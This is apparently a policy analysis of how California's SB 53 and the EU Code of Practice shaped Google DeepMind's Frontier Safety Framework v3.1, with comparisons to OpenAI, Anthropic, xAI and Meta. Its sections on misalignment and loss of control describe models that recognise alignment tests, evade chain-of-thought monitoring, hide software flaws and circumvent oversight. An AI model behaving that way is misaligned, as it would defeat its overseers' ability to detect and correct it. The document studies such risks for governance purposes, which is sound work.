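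Other requirements first appeared in the September amendments, including the items on standards, internal governance and reviews before deployment, the yearly review of the framework, and an explicit duty to "comply with" it. Google had at most twenty days to respond to them before publishing version 3.0. It may have known about some earlier, since technology trade associations were lobbying over the bill, but twenty days is little time to agree on a new approval process for internal deployments.

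Google had much longer to consider the July requirements, but it did not adopt the most distinctive of them. The July bill required developers to describe how they protect weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Version 3.0, published eleven weeks later, dealt only with theft. It also had no procedure for incidents, a requirement that had been public for just as long. Google removed the names of its governance councils a little over two weeks after the Assembly added governance to the bill.

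These omissions make it unlikely that Google used the Californian list to draft version 3.0. They do not show that Google ignored the bill, because a company could sensibly wait to see whether the governor would sign it and then use the three months before it took effect. The new clause on yearly updates is weak evidence that Google used the list. Its "at least once a year" is slightly closer to California's "at least once per year" than to the Code's "every 12 months", but the rest of the clause follows the Code. The reviews of large internal deployments are the only new match that might have come from California.

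Some of the influence ran from Google to California. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in July why the bill should include capability thresholds, it quoted the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, in which Google reported that the model had passed an alert threshold for cyber attacks. It also cited a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The enacted law describes publishing safety frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. In supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that it would formalise what many companies, including Google DeepMind, were doing. The older matches are therefore better evidence of California adopting the companies' methods than of the reverse.

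### What Google changed in April 2026

Version 3.1 kept the basic design and the definitions of the remaining CCLs. Most of its changes concern subjects that EU or Californian rules cover.

| Change in version 3.1 | Does SB 53 ask for it? | Does the EU Code ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) | No, but it allows several tiers | Partly, since it requires tiers |
| Protection of weights against unauthorised modification | Yes, by name | Less directly, through protection against unauthorised access |
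| Protection against insiders | Yes | Yes |
| References to incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Governance section | Yes | Yes |
| Changelog | It asks for reasons, not a log | Yes, with reasons |
| Glossary | No | No |
| Firmer acceptance criteria | No | Yes |
| Acceptance process for misalignment | Partly, since it covers evasion of control | Yes |
| Link to Anthropic's SB 53 framework | No, though it asks about best practice | No |

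The new protection of model weights is the best evidence that California influenced the text. Google DeepMind added "unauthorized modification" to passages that had mentioned only theft or the release of weights. Modification is a separate danger because an employee could weaken a model's safeguards without copying any files out of the company. Google also defined "Security Level 2+", with measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, and inspection of training data for signs of tampering. Together, the two additions cover SB 53's clause on weights, which requires protection against modification and transfer by both insiders and outsiders.

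The evidence is strong but not conclusive. Level 2+ fits both sets of rules, because the EU Code's security commitment also covers insiders and non-state outside attackers. Google's security staff may have wanted these protections anyway. The phrase "unauthorized modification" points more specifically to California.

When a new version of a model is due for release, Google now decides whether it has made a "substantial modification". This new wording also resembles SB 53, which requires developers to explain how they determine that a model is "substantially modified". But such language is common in product regulation, so the similarity is weaker evidence than the clause on weights.

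### Brief answers on incidents, governance and reasons

On incidents, governance and the reasons for changes, Google added text on subjects the rules cover but supplied little detail.

Google DeepMind now says it tries to learn from the "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents", and that information about incidents may lead it to revise a safety case. It does not define an incident, say who investigates one, or give a deadline for reporting.

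The governance section is a single paragraph. Google describes its structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with responsibilities allocated at every level, reviews by legal, compliance and safety staff, and procedures for escalation. The section does not restore the names of the three councils from version 2.0. It might be enough for SB 53, which requires a developer only to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices". It falls well short of the division of responsibilities set out in the EU Code, although Google may have given the AI Office more detail.

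Google's changelog lists six changes but explains only one, the stronger security, which Google says is meant to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. The EU Code calls for an account of how and why a framework has changed, and SB 53 requires a published justification within 30 days of a material modification. The changelog alone only weakly meets either provision. Google may have published its reasons elsewhere, although *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this was the first version without a press release.

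The log also leaves out some changes. Google removed "for example" from the conditions for accepting a risk, which makes the list look complete. It fixed the circular condition on safeguards, so that reviewers now consider how well the safeguards work. SB 53 requires no acceptance criteria, so the Code is the more likely legal reason for these edits. The new heading, "Risk Acceptance Determination", is closer than the old one to the title of the Code's Commitment 4.

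### A process for misalignment

Of the changes in version 3.1, the new treatment of misalignment does the most to close a gap in version 3.0. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called the subject illustrative and set no conditions for accepting the risk. It now lists misalignment among the domains for which it has developed specific scenarios, and gives it a TCL with conditions that a model must meet.

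This TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness. Its definition is almost the same as Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 in version 3.0, but Google's response when a model reaches it is different. Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable without more safeguards, it will add them, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

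Google can accept the risk either if it finds that safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second condition is difficult to apply because a model that has reached this TCL is by definition good at working out its circumstances, so it may recognise alignment tests. Its good behaviour in those tests might then reveal little about how it would act when nobody was testing it. Google would need evidence that does not depend on the model being unaware of the test.

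Version 3.1 makes Google's commitments at the lower level firmer, but it also drops Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which covered models that could undermine human control even under monitoring. Such a model would now reach only the TCL, unless it was also good enough at AI research to reach a CCL. A model that reaches only the TCL needs a risk assessment before release but not a safety case.

Both sets of rules could explain the new process. The EU Code requires acceptance criteria for loss of control, while SB 53 covers models that evade control and requires developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, including from models "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Google was already using very similar wording in February 2025, five months before the bill listed what a framework must contain, when it defined stealth as the ability to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms".

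The TCL for CBRN threats has a weaker connection to the rules. It covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", some of which would be too small to count as catastrophic under California's rules. The EU Code calls for tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Once a model has reached the only CCL for CBRN, a lower tier can't meet that requirement. This TCL also has fewer protections than a CCL, since Google sets no alert threshold for it, recommends no level of security and requires no safety case. Google probably added it to deal with smaller dangers earlier, not because either set of rules required it.

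### Changes that moved away from the rules' wording

Version 3.1 dropped two phrases that already matched the law, which one would not expect if Google had been steadily adapting the framework to it.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised to assess whether the framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", the AI Act's term. Version 3.1 changed this to "significant and severe risk". Google must still carry out the assessment, so it did not retreat from the Code. The edit makes the clause consistent with the rest of the framework, which suggests that Google left "systemic" in by mistake when it adapted the Code's sentence in September.

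Google also replaced "large scale" internal deployments with "high-risk" ones. The old wording was closer to SB 53, which refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company. Google dropped this wording, its closest new match with the bill, after the bill had become law. That makes it less likely that Google took it from the bill in September. The new wording could also exclude extensive internal use that SB 53 covers but Google considers low-risk.

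Other edits made Google's promises more cautious. Google now promises to review the framework every year instead of updating it every year. This matches both SB 53 and the Code, which require a regular review and an update only where appropriate. For the AI research CCLs, Google now lists factors that its assessment "could" take into account, whereas in version 3.0 it stated that the assessment did so. Google also removed the word "reliably" from its statement that it expected its process to "reliably prevent" the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks.

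California law gives developers a reason to choose such words carefully. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). It may also face one for a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The sum is trivial for Google, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would be serious. This may explain the more cautious wording better than any change in Google's view of the risks, though Google has not given a reason.

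The EU Code better explains one further edit. Google removed the cut-off after which it would no longer reassess an older model, and the Code's duty to reassess has no such cut-off. But Google also added a condition, so a new version now requires a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or better performance and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google will therefore reassess older models for longer, but fewer changes will require a full assessment.

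### An outside assessment of version 3.1

A GovAI staff member, giving a personal view, called the revision a "meaningful improvement" in the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer praised the TCLs for addressing risks before they become severe and recommended that other companies consider something similar. The reviewer also welcomed the stronger security, at a time when more people recognise insiders as a serious threat, and found that the clearer description of the process showed how Google puts some of its regulatory obligations into practice.

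The reviewer tentatively approved of Google's decision to keep one document. Anthropic and OpenAI had published separate frameworks for their legal obligations, which the reviewer considered unnecessary. With a single document, outsiders don't have to work out which of a company's promises the law can enforce. But it may also discourage ambitious promises, because the company risks penalties for breaking more of them. SB 53 may not cover the whole document, though. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so failing to follow the section on manipulation might not be a violation.

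The review's criticisms mostly concern missing detail:

- The governance section does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.
- Google says it may involve outside experts, but not when, in what role or with what information.
- Nothing explains where significant CBRN harm ends and severe harm begins.
- The TCL for stealth and situational awareness is vague, and Google does not say which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

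Version 3.1 sets no numerical line between significant and severe harm. If a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people, SB 53 would count the risk as catastrophic. Under version 3.1, nobody outside Google can tell whether that model would reach the CCL, and so need a safety case, or only the TCL. Google could have made the line clear by adopting California's figures or publishing its own.

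### What the April revision suggests about September 2025

SB 53 applied from 1 January 2026, but Google did not publish version 3.1 until 17 April. Unless Google had another framework for California, it relied on version 3.0 for the first three and a half months. Google may have thought version 3.0 adequate, given how little detail the law demands. But if preparing for SB 53 had been a main purpose of the September revision, Google would have had good reason to include incidents, modification of weights and a proper governance section then.

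The April additions look much more like the result of checking the framework against a list. Several are short passages on subjects in SB 53 that version 3.0 had neglected. Google also replaced its link to Anthropic's general safety policy with two links, one of them to Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53. That link is the only reference to the Californian law in version 3.1, and Google does not say that the document is meant to satisfy the law. The link does show that Google's staff knew how a competitor had responded to it.

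The April changes cannot be credited to California alone, because the EU Code also covers incidents, insiders, governance and the reasons for revisions. The Code had required these since July 2025, but Google left them out in September. By April, SB 53 had come into force and the date when the Commission could start imposing fines was approaching. Google published version 3.1 almost exactly midway between those two events, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

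The comparison with the April revision is strong evidence against Californian influence on version 3.0, but only weak evidence against European influence. In September, Google adopted several of the Code's clauses but did not fully cover the Code's list of contents. The April revision, version 3.1, still covers only part of that list and, for example, has no forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers. The comparison also cannot show whether the Code led Google to add the manipulation CCL, because Google had already signed the Code when it wrote both versions.

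## What other developers did before and after the same rules

If the EU Code led Google DeepMind to revise its framework, other developers that signed the Code should have made similar changes, but they only partly did. Companies had also published many of the practices the Code requires before drafting began, so where a company's framework resembles the Code, either could have influenced the other.

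### Company policies before the Code

The first frontier safety frameworks appeared in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum traces them to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and an introduction to the idea by METR. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish such frameworks. METR counts four more companies that have joined since.

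In the voluntary Seoul commitments, companies agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 four days before the Seoul summit and version 2.0 in the week before the Paris summit. The deadline set at Seoul therefore explains the timing of version 2.0 at least as well as the drafting of the Code does. Sixteen months before it published its acceptance criteria, Google had also agreed to decide how much risk was too much.

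By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, most of which first appeared before the final Code. METR found that all twelve described safeguards for deployment and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. A framework with all of these elements would resemble the Code even if the company had written it without consulting the Code.

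### What the Code's drafters could build on

Stelling and other researchers examined this overlap earlier in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, which the University of Oxford hosted in July 2025. They searched safety frameworks, model cards and other documents from more than a dozen companies, including Google DeepMind, for passages on the same subject as each measure in the third draft's safety commitments. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

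The study did not assess whether any company complied with the draft. A passage could be relevant to a measure and still commit the company to much less. But the result shows that the drafters seldom invented new practices. They could build on existing ones, including the capability levels, alert thresholds and safety cases in version 2.0 of Google's framework, which was current at the time.

The Code's practices had precedents across the industry, but one company didn't necessarily follow them all. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Campos (2025) complained that companies were "cherry picking" their practices. Some covered persuasion and some covered cyber attacks, while others did not. He thought Google DeepMind might be the only developer that covered all the usual risks, but wondered whether it had dropped one. Version 2.0 of its framework, then current, had no threshold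 for manipulation. Because practice was so uneven, the industry's habits explain the general design of Google's framework better than they explain the later addition of a manipulation threshold.

Developers also took part in writing the Code. According to Campos, the drafters held more than ten workshops with model providers over ten months, and all the Western frontier developers took part. Whistleblower protection was in all three drafts but not in the final text. Campos suspects that a large company was behind the removal, which he took as a sign that companies "really didn't like it". He said he was not sure, and that a separate EU law on whistleblowers might be part of the reason.

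Campos is not a neutral observer, because SaferAI helped write the framework of another developer, G42, and had published its own approach to risk management, which he said the Code had improved on. But others agree that company frameworks influenced the rules. GovAI describes them as a foundation for the EU rules, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* attributes this to politics, saying that lawmakers could get a bill passed only by working with the industry's existing approach.

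### Where a resemblance means more

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American and international rules and found that they agree more on how to govern frontier AI than on what to govern. Most of the rules include a published framework with thresholds and safeguards, so Google's having one is weak evidence of which rules it was following.

In METR's (2026) comparison of the risks covered by SB 53 and the Code, manipulation is the only one that is in the Code but not in SB 53. A company that added manipulation after July 2025 is therefore more likely to have been responding to the Code than one that added a cyber threshold.

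Campos also identified the parts of the Code he thought would change companies' behaviour most, including the common list of risks that every signatory must cover and the requirement to develop risk scenarios. He thought only Meta had been describing such scenarios publicly. The rules on internal responsibility surprised him most, and he considered them the biggest change from existing practice. He expected the rules on accepting risks to change little, because companies were already doing something similar.

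If Google was adapting to the Code, it would have had most to add in these areas. In version 3.0, Google added manipulation to its list of risks and committed to developing scenarios for it, but said less than before about who was responsible for decisions. It also expanded its text on accepting risks, where Campos expected little change. This pattern is consistent with Google following the Code selectively.

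### Five developers and their documents

Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. OpenAI published a similar document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. Both companies kept their older voluntary policies. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

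| Developer | Signed the safety chapter | Document | Manipulation | Loss of control | Conditions for accepting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Exploratory CCL | Illustrative levels | For misuse and AI research, not misalignment |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Same CCL | TCL for stealth and situational awareness | For misalignment too |
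| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Not tracked | AI self-improvement only | Safeguards must "sufficiently" minimise severe risk |
| OpenAI | Yes | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Exploratory, without tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Remaining risk must be acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Not listed | Automated AI research | Safeguards must keep risk at acceptable levels |
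| Anthropic | Yes | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | Not among the risks announced | Covered, with sabotage | Announced only as capability tiers and mitigations |
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Not listed | Sabotage and automated AI research | Reports explain decisions, but no promise to pause |
| xAI | Yes | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Not listed | Covered | "Risk acceptance criteria", some with numbers |
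| Meta | No | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | Stops development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk |

The rows for xAI and Meta describe the situation in the summer of 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that all five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that some of them lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

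### OpenAI and the return of manipulation

OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it changed its position on manipulation twice. It tracked persuasion as a severe risk before the Code existed, then dropped it in April 2025, while the Code was still in draft. It signed the final Code that summer, but METR's December survey lists only biological and chemical threats, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement for the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI brought manipulation back thirteen months after dropping it, in the document it wrote to meet its legal obligations.

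This return is hard to explain without the Code. OpenAI had decided that persuasion did not belong among its tracked risks, and it did not announce that its view of the science had changed. Its definition of manipulation, "the strategic distortion of human behavior", matches the Code's phrase almost word for word.

But OpenAI does very little with the category. It calls its approach exploratory because the field is new and warns that it may change substantially, much as Google did in version 3.0. It sets no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires them, and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. OpenAI thinks it is best to deal with influence operations by monitoring a model after release, not by testing it beforehand.

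A reasonable argument for this is that a model's ability to write a persuasive post is weak evidence of whether anyone will use it to run ten thousand fake accounts, which monitoring might catch. But monitoring works less well once someone has stolen the model's weights, and it detects harm only after the harm has begun.

The comparison supports the idea that the Code can lead a company to include manipulation in a framework that would otherwise have left it out. It also suggests that Google did more than the Code alone would have led it to do. OpenAI, which had the same legal obligations and was writing eight months later, included only a definition and a paragraph of explanation, whereas Google set a threshold and tested its models on thousands of people. The earlier work of Google's researchers explains that difference better than the law does. It is not known whether the AI Office regards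 OpenAI's paragraph as enough.

### What an openly legal document looks like

OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework exists to meet legal requirements, so the document shows how a developer writes when compliance is the stated purpose. It names SB 53 and the Code on its first page, and its section on accepting risks has the same title as the Code's Commitment 4. Its definition of loss of control uses the same three verbs that Flynn and colleagues used in Google's announcement, about directing, modifying or shutting down a model.

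OpenAI also combined the two sets of rules. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures similar to California's. Its definition of loss of control adds the autonomous crimes that SB 53 lists, such as murder and theft.

In version 3.0, by contrast, Google defined the risks in its own terms. If the main purpose of the whole document had been compliance, it would probably look more like OpenAI's. However, Google had only ten weeks to study the final Code before publishing, while OpenAI had ten months, so the difference is slightly weaker evidence against the compliance explanation than it seems.

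On loss of control, OpenAI went further than Google did in version 3.0. Its three tiers describe a model's autonomy and ability to deceive:

- At tier 1, the model shows basic awareness of its situation and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to.
- At tier 2, it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, and hide flaws in software that survive expert review.
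- At tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. But it says that it reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it will not deploy a model whose risk is too high unless it adds sufficient safeguards. Google had no such rule for misalignment until April 2026. Google was therefore more specific about manipulation, and OpenAI about loss of control. The Code requires tiers for both risks, so it cannot explain this difference.

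Some of the gaps in Google's framework look less significant when compared with OpenAI's framework. The Code requires forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers, but neither company publishes any. OpenAI calls its document a "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework, which implies that the AI Office receives a fuller text. Google may have done the same, so the missing forecasts are poor evidence that it was not trying to comply.

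Google's silence about who makes decisions is harder to excuse in this way, because the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described their decision-makers before the Code was final. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the matter then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In its 2026 document, OpenAI added that the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

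OpenAI faced the same legal scrutiny as Google and still named the people and bodies responsible, so the rules did not force companies to be vague.

### The other signatories, and Meta

Campos named six large developers that had signed the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In METR's December 2025 table, Google is the only one of the six whose public policy lists manipulation. Amazon's policy covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research, and Microsoft's covers similar risks.

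This is good evidence that signing the Code did not by itself lead a company to publish a manipulation threshold, at least in the first five months. It is weaker evidence about what the companies did in private, because several of the policies in METR's table predate the final Code and the companies may have sent the AI Office newer ones. Campos also expected most of the Code's effects to appear by mid-2026, since companies could not change their practices overnight, so Google's September 2025 framework was early by that standard.

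xAI is a closer comparison, since it published its framework less than three weeks after the Code's duties took effect. Besides adopting the Code's term for its acceptance criteria, it designated people as the owners of particular risks, an idea that is also in the Code. METR nevertheless lists only malicious use and loss of control among its risks. xAI had even less time than Google to add a new category, but it evidently did not consider one urgent.

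According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI also argued that a model's expected benefits could outweigh the risks found with a particular benchmark. A developer can adopt the Code's vocabulary and still leave itself wide discretion over releases, as Google did by writing "for example" in its acceptance criteria.

Meta's framework covered only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, the shortest list of risks among the five companies. Meta was also the only one of the five that refused to sign. This fits the compliance explanation, but the refusal cannot be the cause, because Meta had chosen a narrow list before it refused. On one point, Meta promised more than Google, by saying it would stop development if a model reached Meta's critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. It said this two months before Google deleted its sentence about putting development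 on hold.

### Why some companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI give similar reasons for separating legal compliance from their voluntary policies. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even when that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the legal requirements. OpenAI wants its older Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks. It notes that the framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the computing-power thresholds that determine which models the laws cover.

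Liability is another obvious reason, though neither company mentions it. A company that includes only what the law requires in the framework it publishes under SB 53 can experiment elsewhere without risking a penalty each time it falls short.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, considers it unnecessary to have separate documents for voluntary commitments and legal compliance. Lawmakers modelled the rules on company frameworks, so a good framework should need only modest additions to satisfy them. Having two documents also creates duplication. Anthropic's voluntary policy now commits it to regular Risk Reports, and GovAI's Williams and Freund note that these contain broadly the same information that SB 53 and the Code already require companies to report.

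A more serious problem is that the two documents can end up covering different risks. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber attacks and radiological and nuclear threats. When the company revised its voluntary policy less than ten weeks later, it removed radiological and nuclear risks from the list, along with its references to cyber operations. Someone who read only one document would be misled about which risks Anthropic manages.

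The same revision ended Anthropic's implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments, but the pause commitment was in its voluntary policy, which it had just distinguished from its framework under that law. But Anthropic dropped the commitment openly, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. Williams and Freund concluded that admitting this was better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. The old policy had also contained an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards.

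In September 2025, Google deleted the general warning that its adoption of the framework might depend on other developers. Five months later, Anthropic made its own dependence on other developers more prominent. One would expect this difference if legal obligations affect what companies are willing to write, because Google had to use its only framework for compliance, while Anthropic did not have to use its voluntary policy that way. But the two companies may also have disagreed about how much one developer can achieve alone.

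Having two documents can also let a developer make stronger commitments. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and under certain conditions an outside party must review them. Google has no equivalent, and the reviewer who welcomed its single document also recommended that Google publish such reports.

### How much five companies can show

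These companies did not respond to the rules independently. Google's framework links to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's caveat about manipulation resembles Google's so closely that OpenAI may have drawn on it. The companies also revise their policies on different schedules, so a survey in any one month would cover some policies before a revision and others after. Google had an established team studying manipulation, which could have led it to act sooner than a company without one under the same rules.

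Most of the large signatories had not published a threshold for each of the four risks by the end of 2025, which rules out the simplest compliance explanation, that companies publish all four once they sign the Code. OpenAI was tracking persuasion before drafting of the Code began, so companies did not need the Code to take manipulation seriously. The Code seems to have led OpenAI to restore a risk it had chosen to drop, and it may have pushed Google to set a threshold for the same risk. A firmer answer would require a developer that had done as much research on manipulation as Google but was not subject to the EU rules, and none of the large Western developers fits that description.
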